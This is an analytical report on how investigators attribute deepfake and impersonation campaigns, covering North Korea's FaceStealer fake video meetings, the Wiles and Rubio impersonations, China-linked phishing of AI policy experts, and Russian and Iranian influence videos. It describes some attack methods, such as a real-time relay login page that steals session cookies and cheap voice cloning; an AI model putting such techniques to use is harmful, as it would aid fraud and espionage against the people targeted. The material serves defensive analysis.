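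- HIDDENCALL, a backdoor that HYPERCALL installed, used the same code libraries and the same unusual prefix in the names of its functions. Mandiant judged with high confidence that UNC1069 used HYPERCALL and HIDDENCALL as parts of a single attack.

The Diamond Model prescribes this kind of pivoting from one capability to the next. Malware that resembles UNC1069's work needs particular caution, because the Olympic Destroyer forgers copied their fingerprint from BlueNoroff, which overlaps with UNC1069. But they only had to copy one record. To forge what Mandiant found, someone would have had to obtain SUGARLOADER and write new, working programs that imitated its developers' habits. The developers' mistakes also suggest that the malware wasn't forged. HYPERCALL contained settings that did nothing, which Inman and Hernandez take as a sign that some of UNC1069's programmers are less skilled than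 those of other North Korean groups.

The seized videos are better evidence than domains or malware because each one shows a person whom the FBI can try to identify and question. If a victim remembers seeing a certain colleague in a fake meeting, and the colleague's clip turns up on the hackers' infrastructure, the attacks on the two people are very probably linked, even if they share no domain or malware. A false flag of this kind would also be very hard to build, since the forger would need hundreds of secret recordings of real people in the cryptocurrency business. The public has seen only some redacted and blurred examples.

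### Linking the hackers to North Korea

Everything described so far could be the work of a skilled criminal gang. Criminals often steal cryptocurrency, so the choice of targets is much weaker evidence of a state sponsor than it would be if the hackers were after troop numbers. In the summary of its notice, the FBI attributes the thefts to North Korean state-sponsored hackers in one sentence, without giving a confidence level or its reasons.

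It lists seven names by which the public may know the hackers: Sapphire Sleet, UNC1069, Dangerous Password, CryptoCore, APT38, BlueNoroff and Stardust Chollima. Sapphire Sleet is Microsoft's name, Stardust Chollima is CrowdStrike's, BlueNoroff is Kaspersky's, and Mandiant uses both UNC1069 and APT38. The list helps a company check whether a warning from its own supplier concerns the same threat, but it wrongly presents the names as exact synonyms. Inman and Hernandez write only that BlueNoroff overlaps with UNC1069, and Mandiant keeps two names because it is tracking two sets of intrusions.

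APT38 is the least specific of the seven. Greig describes it as North Korea's leading military hacking group, responsible for the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank. Michael Barnhart, who researches North Korean hackers at the security firm DTEX, told him that the group was split into several arms after the theft succeeded. If so, an attribution to APT38 identifies something like a parent organisation, and the team that held the fake meetings would be one part of it.

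The differences affect how far one investigator's evidence supports another's conclusion. Mandiant has tracked UNC1069 since 2018 and suspects with high confidence that it has a link to North Korea. That judgement covers the intrusions Mandiant has grouped under this name, so it supports the FBI's attribution of all the FaceStealer thefts only to the extent that the FBI has grouped the same intrusions together. Inman and Hernandez state the North Korean link in their profile of the group without explaining the basis for it, so a reader can follow the reasoning that connects the infected Mac to UNC1069 much more easily than the reasoning that connects UNC1069 to North Korea.

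A money trail might have closed this gap, but the one that US officials described in November 2026 came from a different theft. On the day of the FBI's notice, the Justice Department (2026) announced the seizure of FaceStealer's cloud infrastructure and the court-authorised seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion stolen from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Thieves had taken about $6.3 billion from Binance the month before. The FBI and Binance attributed that theft to TraderTraitor, which Barnhart describes as another offshoot of APT38. Cryptocurrency platforms froze about $2.7 billion of the money before the thieves could move it.

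The rest is hard to follow. Greig reports that, according to Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, the launderers created worthless tokens and traded them through automated exchanges, so that no money passed directly from the wallets holding the stolen funds to the wallets receiving them. Barnhart had earlier said that TraderTraitor usually sells what it steals immediately to Chinese money launderers. An investigator who followed such money would therefore often arrive at a launderer and need other evidence to identify the thief.

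An FBI agent told Greig that it was unclear whether the Binance hackers had used FaceStealer, so the traced billions are not evidence about the fake meetings. Otto and Greig report the $400 million total but don't describe the wallets the money passed through. The FBI may well have traced that money, and its confidence may be partly based on that, but any tracing is not public.

The courts played a limited part in the case. The FBI obtained a warrant for the 900 videos, so a judge found probable cause to believe they were connected with a crime. A judge can approve such a warrant after hearing only the government's side and without deciding who the criminals work for. Neither Otto nor Greig mentions charges against any individual, whereas American prosecutors eventually brought charges over Olympic Destroyer.

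| Evidence | What outsiders can check | What rests on the FBI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Domains and servers | Addresses that the FBI and Mandiant have published | Who controlled the seized infrastructure |
| Malware | Mandiant's analysis of one infected Mac | That the same hackers carried out the other thefts |
| Hijacked accounts | Warnings that some owners have posted | What victims told the FBI in interviews |
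| Videos | Blurred examples | The size of the library and how the hackers used it |
| Money | Little or nothing for FaceStealer | The $400 million total and where it went |
| North Korean direction | Agreement among security firms | Any intercepts, sources or personnel records |

The attribution is still probably right. The FBI, Mandiant and Kaspersky have different customers and sources, and all three link this kind of fake meeting to North Korean hackers. Kaspersky is a Russian company with no obvious reason to help the United States blame North Korea. The three read one another's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, but an error would have had to go unnoticed through years of scrutiny by competitors.

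Greig's description of APT38 suggests that the hackers belong to North Korea's armed forces. If they do, an accuser would not have to prove that Pyongyang ordered or controlled any particular theft, whereas it would need proof of state orders or control in the case of the Russian pranksters. The FBI's phrase "state-sponsored" could describe either soldiers or outsiders whom the state supports. Justice Department officials said that North Korea pays for its weapons programme by stealing cryptocurrency.

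### Recordings or deepfakes

The technology behind the faces was in dispute long before the FBI published its notice. In June 2025 the American security firm Huntress reported that an employee of a cryptocurrency foundation had joined a Zoom meeting where hackers impersonated several of the foundation's senior leaders. Huntress called the faces deepfakes, but the hackers could have produced the same meeting with stolen webcam recordings if they had first broken into those leaders' computers.

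In October 2025, Kaspersky described a campaign in which hackers invited technology executives and venture capitalists to fake investment meetings. It named the campaign GhostCall and attributed it to BlueNoroff. Its researchers first assumed that AI had generated the other participants, but then discovered that the faces came from real recordings of earlier victims, whom the hackers had secretly filmed. The FBI documented the same method on a much larger scale a year later.

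The hackers were nonetheless using AI. Inman and Hernandez cite Kaspersky's claim that BlueNoroff had modified images with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they report that UNC1069 uses Google's Gemini to develop tools and research its targets. In November 2025, Google's analysts had written that the group was moving from using AI for office work to using it in its lures. A deepfake was therefore a plausible explanation when Mandiant investigated its own case.

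The victim in that case reported seeing the chief executive of another cryptocurrency company in a video that appeared to be a deepfake. Inman and Hernandez acknowledged that Mandiant could not recover any forensic evidence of AI use, which is not very surprising, since the video came from the hackers' website and may not have left a copy on the victim's computer. They also noted that the story resembled an earlier public report in which hackers had allegedly used deepfakes. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the earlier victim had mistaken a recording for a deepfake, the later one could easily have made the same mistake. The phrase "AI-Enabled Social Engineering" in their title is stronger than their evidence about the video justifies, although the group's known use of AI to edit images gives it some support.

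In its November 2026 notice, the FBI confirmed that the hackers make deepfakes and called this an emerging practice. They turn public photographs or videos of well-known people in the cryptocurrency business into footage that can pass for a webcam feed. This lets them impersonate people whose computers they have never infected, showing them in meetings either alone or alongside recordings of real victims. But the FBI added that the scheme "currently continues to overwhelmingly rely on the theft of genuine victim videos".

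This makes the account of Mandiant's victim somewhat more credible, because the chief executive of another company is the sort of person the FBI says the hackers fake. The meeting Huntress described is harder to judge, because the stolen recordings typically show colleagues the target knew well, but the leaders of a cryptocurrency foundation may also be famous enough to attract a deepfake. The FBI might be able to settle both cases by searching its 900 videos for the people involved. A clip that matched what the victim saw would show that no AI was needed, but failing to find one would prove little, because the hackers may have kept other recordings elsewhere.

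Knowing whether a fake meeting used AI-generated or stolen video matters for defence as well as for the historical record. A detector built to find AI-generated faces would correctly classify a stolen webcam clip as a genuine recording, and a target who relied on that result would be falsely reassured that the meeting was real. The FBI expects the precautions it recommends to help against both kinds of video.

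### "Deepfake" headlines and "super intelligence"

Some of the coverage reversed the FBI's emphasis. The full headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) ends with "Using Deepfake Video Calls", which presents a secondary technique as the means of the whole theft and attributes that claim to the FBI. The site's one-line summary mentions only "fake video calls". CyberSec24's *FBI Seizes Deepfake Video-Call Crypto Theft Network* (2026), which draws on that story, repeats the label in its headline. Readers of the text would learn that the hackers could show either prerecorded footage or a deepfake of a prominent person, but not that they nearly always used the footage.

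Other journalists described the scheme accurately. *Stolen webcam clips of 900+ victims* (Zorz, 2026) led with the recordings, and *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026) explained in Newsweek that the hackers secretly filmed people through their webcams and used the footage to trick their contacts.

The Justice Department may have encouraged the deepfake version. The subtitle of its release calls FaceStealer a "Super Intelligence-Enabled Social Engineering Campaign", which puts the technology first, even though the FBI listed the technology among its "Additional Warnings" the same day. In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, and nobody has suggested that North Korean thieves have such a system.

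"Super intelligence", or SI, is the term many American officials now have to use for AI. President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A week later, a Justice Department memo told employees to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in public communications, policy documents and, where appropriate, court filings, as Goudsward (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Justice Dept tells staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The FBI is part of the department, so its notice has a heading about the "Emerging Use of SI to Generate Deepfake Videos", which refers to ordinary AI deepfakes.

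Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, written for the privacy association IAPP, that the change is one of vocabulary and that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. On 6 December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". Anyone searching American government documents from late 2026 for cases of AI impersonation therefore has to look for both terms.

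## Messages and calls impersonating senior officials

In 2024 and 2025, impostors posed as a former Ukrainian foreign minister, the White House chief of staff and the US secretary of state. They left little more than a few calls, texts and voicemails, whereas the North Korean hackers left infected computers, web addresses and a library of stolen videos. Officials and journalists reported or suspected that the impostors had used AI, but nobody has publicly proved who they were or whether a state employed them.

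### The call to Senator Cardin

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, held a video call with someone he took for Dmytro Kuleba, who had stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. *Lawmakers 'Bullseye and Bait' in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, describes the false Kuleba as a deepfake and the call as an attempt to get sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons. According to the article, people briefed on the FBI's investigation suggested that the Russian government could be responsible, and that the caller was goading Cardin into remarks that would be useful as propaganda.

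Those two aims suggest different kinds of caller, because a spy trying to learn about weapons would want to keep the call secret, while a propagandist would have to publish it. Vovan and Lexus publish their calls and choose targets that suit the Russian government, though there is no proof that it gives them orders. So even proof that the call to Cardin was meant for Russian propaganda would not show that the state had ordered it. The suspicion is also second-hand, from unnamed people who spoke only of a possibility, and the Congressional Research Service ranks such claims just above the victim's own suspicions.

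The claim that AI produced the face is also hard to check. Kuleba gave many filmed interviews as minister, and an impostor could have used that footage to train a deepfake or could have replayed clips of it, as the Klitschko impostor apparently did. An analyst with a recording of the call could compare it with the interviews to look for matching frames, but no such comparison is public.

### The messages in Susie Wiles's name

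In the spring of 2025, senators, governors, business leaders and others received texts and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The Associated Press' *US government is investigating messages impersonating Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the messages did not come from her number but that the sender seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. Some recipients at first took the texts for official White House requests, while others thought they did not sound like her. According to Biometric Update's *AI voice deepfake of US Secretary of State triggers global security alert*, the impostor asked for money and a list of possible presidential pardons.

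The evidence for AI was that some people heard a voice like Wiles's on the telephone. The Associated Press wrote only that AI may have generated the voice, and a human caller who happened to sound like her could have been mistaken for her.

Trump told reporters that the intruders had "breached the phone". According to Biometric Update, officials confirmed that somebody had compromised her contact list but said her phone number remained secure. That leaves open whether anyone broke into the phone itself. The answer could help narrow down who the impostor is, because breaking into a phone usually takes more skill than getting a contact list from a cloud account or an app that has permission to read it.

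Washington Examiner's *FBI investigating messages sent to politicians from someone impersonating Susie Wiles* cites the Journal's report that FBI officials had told the White House they did not suspect a foreign country. This is the only report of an official view on a sponsor. The officials were still trying to work out what the impostor wanted, so they could have changed their view later. Their view is still better evidence than inferring that Iran was responsible from its recent hacking. The Associated Press noted that Iranian hackers had stolen documents a year earlier from Trump's campaign, which Wiles had helped to manage.

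### The cloned voice of Marco Rubio

On 3 July 2025 the State Department sent a cable to every US embassy and consulate about someone impersonating Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The Washington Post obtained the cable, and Hudson and Natanson made the case public in *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*. In mid-June the impostor had opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two received voicemails, and one received a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. Officials would not name the recipients or describe the messages, and it was unclear whether anyone had replied.

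CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* quotes the department's judgement that the impostor "likely aimed to manipulate targeted individuals using AI-generated text and voice messages". The department applied "likely" only to the aim. It treated the use of AI as settled and did not explain how it knew. The claim is easy to believe for the voice messages, because a voicemail leaves a recording that analysts can examine and cloning a voice has become simple. Hany Farid, who specialises in digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hudson and Natanson that 15 to 20 seconds of audio are enough. The claim is harder to establish for the text, because no analyst can reliably prove that a language model wrote a short message, and a person can imitate Rubio's style without AI.

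The Signal account's display name was "marco.rubio@state.gov", but Signal users can type any display name they want. Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice* cites NBC's finding that this was not a working email address, so the name was no sign that the impostor had access to the State Department's systems.

### How the Rubio messages became Russian

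The State Department used the same cable to warn diplomats about another set of impersonations. Hansler, in *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*, quotes the department as calling the two sets "two distinct campaigns". They had little in common except that the impersonators pretended to work for the department.

| | Rubio impersonation | Gmail phishing |
|---|---|---|
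| Start | Mid-June 2025 | April 2025 |
| False identity | Marco Rubio | An invented State Department official |
| Channel | Signal and text messages | Email |
| Targets | Foreign ministers, a governor, a member of Congress | Think tank scholars, Eastern European activists and dissidents, journalists, former officials |
| Technique | Voice and text that the department called AI-generated | Invitation to a meeting, then a request to connect an outside application to the target's Gmail |
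| Culprit | "Unknown actor" | An actor that security companies tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR |

The finding about the phishing had support outside the government. Researchers at Google and at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates hacking of civil society, had described a matching operation the month before. One target was Keir Giles, a British expert on Russian influence operations. The hackers made their emails to him look official by including four apparently false state.gov addresses. Citizen Lab believed the hackers knew that the State Department's mail server seemed to accept messages to addresses that did not exist. Giles received no bounced emails that would have shown the addresses were false. Google suspected a link to APT29, a hacking group that US officials connect with the SVR.

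Some journalists treated the two campaigns as separate. Reuters reported that neither the cable nor US officials had named a suspect for the Rubio messages, in a story the Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran as *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. CBS News called the phishing "separate and unrelated", which is slightly stronger than "distinct". Without knowing who sent the Rubio messages, nobody can be sure that it wasn't the phishers.

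Other accounts made the two campaigns seem more closely related. The news site Capital Brief reported that the authorities did not know who was behind the Rubio messages, then that a "similar campaign" in April was the work of a Russia-linked hacker. The comparison is defensible, since both campaigns involved people posing as State Department staff, but it leaves out that the department had distinguished between them.

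Biometric Update wrongly attributed the state.gov email domain and forged department branding to the Rubio impostor. Both came from the Russia-linked phishing campaign, which the article correctly describes as a separate operation further down. The article argues that an operation this sophisticated could not be a prank or a scam for money and probably reflected an "intelligence-grade effort", though it also mentions an official who reportedly called the impersonation "not very sophisticated". Its case that a spy agency was responsible therefore relied partly on details from a different operation, which investigators had already linked to a spy agency.

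Cybernews' *Russian actors suspected of AI deepfakes impersonating US State Secretary Marco Rubio* (2025) attributes the suspicion to the State Department in its opening sentence, although the department had written "unknown actor" and the article itself later refers to "an unknown bad actor". The department had described the phishers as having extensive knowledge of its naming conventions, but the article presents this remark as if it were about Rubio's impostor. It also calls the phishing "another deepfake attack", although the published descriptions of that campaign mention no synthetic media. An executive at the security firm SecurityScorecard told the site that a suspected Russian link was not entirely surprising, because Eastern Europe was a hub for malicious cyber activity. He was reacting to the supposed suspicion and added no evidence about the Rubio messages, but a reader could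 easily have taken his comment for independent support. The AI Incident Database keeps a copy of the article.

Russia may still have been responsible. It had an obvious interest in what foreign ministers would tell Rubio, and the cable did not rule out Russian involvement. But the difference in method counts slightly against the phishers having sent the Rubio messages too. A Google researcher told Hansler that the phishers built rapport with "extensive and patient" effort, whereas the Rubio impersonator left voicemails for people who could check with Rubio's office.

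The coverage also got simpler facts wrong. The Cipher Brief wrote that recordings of Rubio had deceived at least five government officials and three foreign ministers. This counts eight people as deceived, when the impostor had contacted five. Mishcon de Reya's *AI impersonation of US senator sparks national security concerns* (2025), a law firm's note, calls Rubio a senator in its title, though he was Secretary of State by then, and describes the Signal display name as a fraudulent email address.

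OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Impersonates U.S. Secretary of State to Target Officials* wrongly identifies the impersonated official as Antony Blinken, who had left office in January 2025. The OECD marks the entry's summary as AI-generated. Some headlines of the Japanese news articles it links to name Rubio, but several mention only "the US secretary of state", and a language model trained mostly on text from Blinken's years in office might well fill in his name. The summary correctly describes the culprits as "unknown actors".

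### The FBI's alerts

In mid-May 2025, before the Wiles and Rubio cases became public, the FBI warned that "malicious actors" were using texts and AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior US officials. The impostors wanted access to the personal accounts of state and federal officials. They could then use one account to try to get information or money from the owner's colleagues and contacts.

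On 19 December 2025 the FBI issued a new alert, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, which traces the activity back to 2023. The bureau had originally dated it from April 2025. The impostors had posed as White House and cabinet officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and had also written to officials' relatives and acquaintances. They typically opened with a text message on a subject the target knew well and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app. There they might propose a meeting with the president or mention that a company was considering the target for its board. They then asked for passport copies, bank transfers, introductions to other people, or a code that gave them the target's contact list.

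The FBI calls all this a "campaign", which suggests a single operation, but CyberScoop's *FBI says 'ongoing' deepfake impersonation of U.S. gov officials* notes that the bureau did not specify how many people or groups were involved. The earlier starting date makes a single operator somewhat less likely, because over two or more years anyone could have picked up the method from news coverage or the FBI's warning. The December alert contains no names, suspected country or confidence level.

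By early December 2026, no arrest, charge or official attribution had become public in the Wiles or Rubio cases. Police sometimes identify people who use the same techniques for fraud. *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses* (Kapko, 2026) reports that three men were accused of impersonating chief executives and lawyers to make accounting staff send large wire transfers. A company that has lost money this way can give the police the receiving account. The foreign ministers contacted by the Rubio impersonator are not known to have sent anything that investigators could trace.

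### Why these messages are hard to trace

An impostor on Signal needs a phone number to register, and can buy one cheaply, use it for a few days and abandon it. Signal cannot read its users' messages and stores little about them, so a court order would give investigators only the phone number and the dates the account was registered and last connected. An ordinary email provider could supply the IP addresses used to log in, stored messages and account recovery details. Proofpoint connected Vovan and Lexus's many false identities because the pair kept copying new email addresses into old correspondence. Analysts cannot use that method on an impostor who opens one account for one persona.

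The recording does not identify the operator either. Voicemails work well for impostors, Farid said, because they are "not interactive". The operator types a script and never has to answer an unexpected question, speak in their own voice or show the room they are in. A detector might show that the clip is synthetic, and a watermark might show which company's software made it. The company's customer records would then be the best way to identify the operator, unless the operator had used a false name or software that runs on their own computer. In the Rubio case, the public knows of only two voicemails, and nobody has published either.

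Some observers thought the choice of targets was a clue. Counterintelligence sources told Biometric Update that an impostor with contact details for foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress probably got them from an insider, a hacked directory or an earlier phishing victim. According to the FBI's December alert, impostors who have copied a victim's contact list write to the people on it, posing as the victim or as somebody those people would expect to hear from. One phished official could therefore have been the source of several of the numbers. The North Korean hackers find their next targets in much the same way, but in their case the FBI has seized servers and interviewed many victims. It has published no comparable links between the false officials' messages.

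The impostors' requests fit criminals as well as spies. According to the FBI, some asked about trade and security negotiations, which would interest a foreign intelligence service, and others asked for bank transfers. A passport copy is useful to both criminals and spies. Wiles's impostor wanted money and a list of potential pardons. The list could interest a government, a lobbyist or a swindler planning to sell false promises of clemency. The type of request is also unreliable evidence of who sent it, since spies can ask for money to look like criminals, and information from officials can be sold.

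The level of skill also doesn't distinguish states from criminals. Farid told Hudson and Natanson that operations like this do not require sophisticated actors, but intelligence services can use cheap tools too. In June 2025, around the time the Rubio impersonation began, Ukraine's security service announced that Russian agents were posing as its officers to recruit Ukrainians for sabotage. That same month, two Canadian agencies warned that scammers were using AI to impersonate senior officials in order to steal money or information or to plant malware. An investigator who knew only that someone had impersonated an official could not have told whether a state or a criminal was responsible.

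### The emails that Proofpoint linked to China

Proofpoint, the security firm that tracked Vovan and Lexus, got considerably further in attributing a set of email impersonations. On 1 October 2026 it published *Hallucinating Credibility*, about a group that it calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. In July the hackers posed as prominent economists and AI policy specialists to steal login details.

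*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, from 8 July, hackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House's science and technology office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. In February they had posed as a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic. The first email was a harmless invitation, such as to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Anyone who replied got a shortened link, which led through several redirects to an imitation of Microsoft's OneDrive login page.

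The page passed whatever the victim typed to Microsoft in real time, so Microsoft accepted the password and one-time code. The hackers kept the session cookie, a small file that websites use to recognize a user who has already logged in, and could then read the victim's email without logging in again. They had built the page from Frameless BitB, an open-source kit, and added their own module, which tracked each victim's progress through the login, entered codes as they arrived and ticked "Keep me signed in".

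A Reuters story, *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026), lists the grounds for the attribution: the kinds of malware the group used, its internet infrastructure, and targets that matched the priorities of Chinese intelligence. These grounds are of unequal weight:

- **Malware** is potentially the strongest evidence if few other groups have the same programs. It presumably comes from the group's wider activity, since the July emails led to a login page. The open-source kit proves nothing about nationality because anyone can download it, but the module that the hackers wrote themselves could help analysts recognise their next campaign.
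- **Infrastructure** can tie the emails in Parker's name to earlier ones. Proofpoint has followed the group since at least April 2025, through attempts on think tanks, universities, law firms and defence contractors in the United States and Japan, so it had many domains and servers to compare.
- **Targets** are the weakest evidence about the operator but the most useful about the purpose. The recent campaign went after fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, among them experts on AI regulation and export controls. A thief after money would hardly choose so few people for their knowledge of policy. Other governments and some companies would also like to read their email.

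Proofpoint concluded that the campaign probably served Chinese intelligence gathering, which is a judgement about who benefits. "China-aligned" is also a looser term than "state-directed", and the phrase "Chinese hackers" in the Reuters headline obscures the distinction. Neither Reuters nor Mascellino reports evidence of an order, a payment or a named officer. Mascellino says this was the first public report on TA419, so rival firms had not yet published assessments of the finding. China's embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied that it spies on foreign computers. Parker told Reuters that Chinese involvement made sense to her, but she based this on the rivalry between the two countries and had no technical evidence of her own.

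A precedent makes the finding somewhat more plausible. In the summer of 2025, people involved in US-Chinese trade policy received emails that appeared to come from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reports that the messages went out before a meeting between the two governments in Sweden and asked for comments on draft legislation. Proofpoint attributed emails sent in Moolenaar's name that July and August to TA415, another China-aligned group, and said it regularly sees state-aligned hackers impersonate prominent people this way. Two groups using the same trick on similar targets is consistent with shared intelligence priorities but does not prove them, because the trick was public knowledge by September 2025.

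The emails were about AI, but there is no reported evidence that the hackers used it to write them. The title *Hallucinating Credibility* alludes to AI hallucination, but neither Reuters nor Mascellino describes a cloned voice, a generated face or text from a language model. The hackers could have drafted the invitations with a chatbot, but that would not change Proofpoint's grounds for the attribution. Alex Engler, a former White House official who received an invitation in Parker's name, told Reuters that it "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in his field about it and learned that the sender was an impostor.

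## Influence operations that used synthetic video

The hackers who posed as Lynne Parker wrote to fewer than ten people and hoped that nobody else would notice. An influence operation is a covert effort to change what a foreign public or its leaders believe, so its operators need an audience and publish their video. Experts can often tell within hours that the video is synthetic. But publication makes the operators harder to find, because thousands of people who had no part in making the video may share it. Investigators also often have no malware to analyze.

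### The false surrender of Volodymyr Zelensky

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a video about a minute long appeared to show President Zelensky telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers briefly placed it on the website of Ukraine 24, a national television station, and ran a similar message on the news ticker of its live broadcast, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). The ticker also claimed that Zelensky had fled Kyiv.

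Only the video of Zelensky was synthetic. The lips matched the words passably, but viewers noticed that the accent was wrong, and Fortune (2022) described his head as crudely placed on a pale, motionless body. Dark Reading's *Pro-Russian Information Operations Escalate in Ukraine War* nonetheless called it a sophisticated deepfake. Zelensky replied the same day with his own video. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the fake, while accounts on the Russian network VKontakte spread it. It is unclear how many people saw it.

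According to siliconindia's *Impact of Information Operations in Russia-Ukraine Crisis*, Mandiant found that the text on the defaced website matched the text on the ticker, and that the picture of Zelensky on the site seemed to be a still from the deepfake. The same people therefore very probably carried out both intrusions, and they had at least seen the video.

Ukraine 24 blamed the hack on "enemy hackers" in a statement that Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reproduces. Ukraine's military intelligence agency had warned earlier that month that a state might use deepfakes to spread panic. Neither the statement nor the warning is evidence of who made the video. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined a copy that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel had posted. Its *Russian War Report* (2022) notes that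 the file's metadata gives a creation time two hours before the channel uploaded it. This would be suspicious if the channel had the file before the hackers published it. But saving or converting a video can give it a new creation time, so the metadata may show only when somebody made a copy.

Destructive cyberattacks hit Ukraine around the same time as some of the false messages. Malware from those attacks might have led analysts to a known group, but Mandiant could not definitively link the attacks to the messages. Russia is still the most likely culprit, because few others would have broken into a Ukrainian broadcaster that month to tell the army to surrender. That reasoning relies on motive, and any volunteer hacker who supported the invasion had the same motive as a Russian intelligence service.

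### The newsreader on the hijacked streams

In December 2023, hackers interrupted European channels that viewers in the United Arab Emirates were watching through a streaming box. They showed a message, then a newsreader presenting a bulletin on the suffering of Palestinian children, according to a local news report cited in L'Orient Today's *Microsoft publishes report on Iranian cyberattacks*. Viewers in Britain and Canada reported similar interruptions. The newsreader was apparently AI-generated, and Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* (2024) calls this the first Iranian influence operation the company had detected in which AI played a key part. The newsreader does not seem to have been a copy of a real person, so the video was synthetic but not a deepfake.

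A group calling itself For Humanity claimed responsibility on Telegram and posted videos of itself breaking into three streaming services. Such claims can be false. In October 2023, another persona, Soldiers of Solomon, claimed to have hacked the security cameras at Israel's Nevatim air base, but its footage came from a town north of Tel Aviv that has a Nevatim Street. For Humanity's claims were more credible because they matched what viewers and news outlets in three countries had reported.

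Microsoft's *Iran surges cyber-enabled influence operations in support of Hamas* (2024) attributes For Humanity to Cotton Sandstorm, a group that Microsoft places within Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Cotton Sandstorm regularly creates new personas, promotes them through networks of false social media accounts, and sends bulk texts or emails to boast of its attacks. The report does not show how these habits, or any technical evidence, connect the group to For Humanity, and it gives no confidence level. For a persona called Cyber Toufan Al-Aksa, however, Microsoft acknowledges that it lacks strong forensic evidence of a link to Iran and that a partner outside the country might be running it. The absence of a similar caveat about For Humanity suggests that Microsoft had better evidence in that case, but outsiders cannot check.

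In October 2024 the FBI, the US Treasury and Israel's cyber directorate also attributed the operation to the same group, which they call Emennet Pasargad. The FBI's *New Tradecraft of Iranian Cyber Group Aria Sepehr Ayandehsazan aka Emennet Pasargad* (2024) explains that the group used an Iranian company as cover for its staffing and finances. The group also set up two hosting businesses, Server-Speed and VPS-Agent, which bought server space from European providers and passed it on to the group's hackers. A provider investigating an attack would have seen an apparently legitimate reseller with an anonymous customer.

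Once investigators know who owns such a reseller, they can use its servers to connect operations that seemed unrelated. The group used VPS-Agent when it broke into a French company's display screens to protest against Israeli athletes at the 2024 Olympics. A shared reseller does not prove that two operations are connected, however, since the group also supplied hosting to people in Lebanon. The advisory lists dozens of internet addresses and domains but does not identify which, if any, led to For Humanity.

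### Storm-1516 and the French investigation

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian network that has spread invented stories since 2023. The most detailed public account of it is a May 2025 analysis of 77 of its operations by VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online. VIGINUM judged that the network's main aim was to discredit Ukraine's government, most likely so that Western countries would stop their aid. The network also attacked European politicians, particularly around elections. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Storm-1516* reports at least 20 operations meant to influence national elections.

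Much of the network's output can be made without AI. VIGINUM found deepfakes alongside other videos of varying quality, some performed by amateur actors. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) describes a fake BBC report that linked a stolen Cézanne painting to Zelensky, and says that JD Vance, now the US vice president, repeated one of the network's stories. Maitland and Lee (2025), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, write that the network's claims often get millions of views. The network pays some accounts and runs others itself, so the totals may include views it arranged.

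VIGINUM followed the stories from account to account. The operators first publish a video through a throwaway account or pay someone to post it. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* adds that the person in the video often poses as a whistleblower or citizen journalist. Foreign news outlets then carry the story, probably for a fee, which gives later posts something to cite. Finally, pro-Russian influencers and other Russian networks spread it. An analyst who has seen this sequence many times can recognise the next operation from the order in which accounts and websites pick up a story, even if the story is new.

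### Evidence that does not depend on malware

Attributing a campaign like this takes several kinds of evidence. A framework from NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence sorts them into technical traces (such as domains and metadata), behaviour (how the operators work), and context (including the stories they tell and when). The framework also sets confidence levels, partly because the EU now bases sanctions and platform regulation on attribution findings.

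Attribution usually starts with **repeated accounts and personas**. In Moldova's 2025 election campaign, Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* found a set of accounts that systematically promoted stories from Storm-1516 and from R-FBI, a Russian foundation. Some belonged to invented journalists, and others were fan pages for famous people such as Ivanka Trump. It is hard to explain as a coincidence why invented journalists would keep promoting the same two sources, though a single shared story would prove nothing. The set also included real pro-Russian influencers, who may have acted without instructions.

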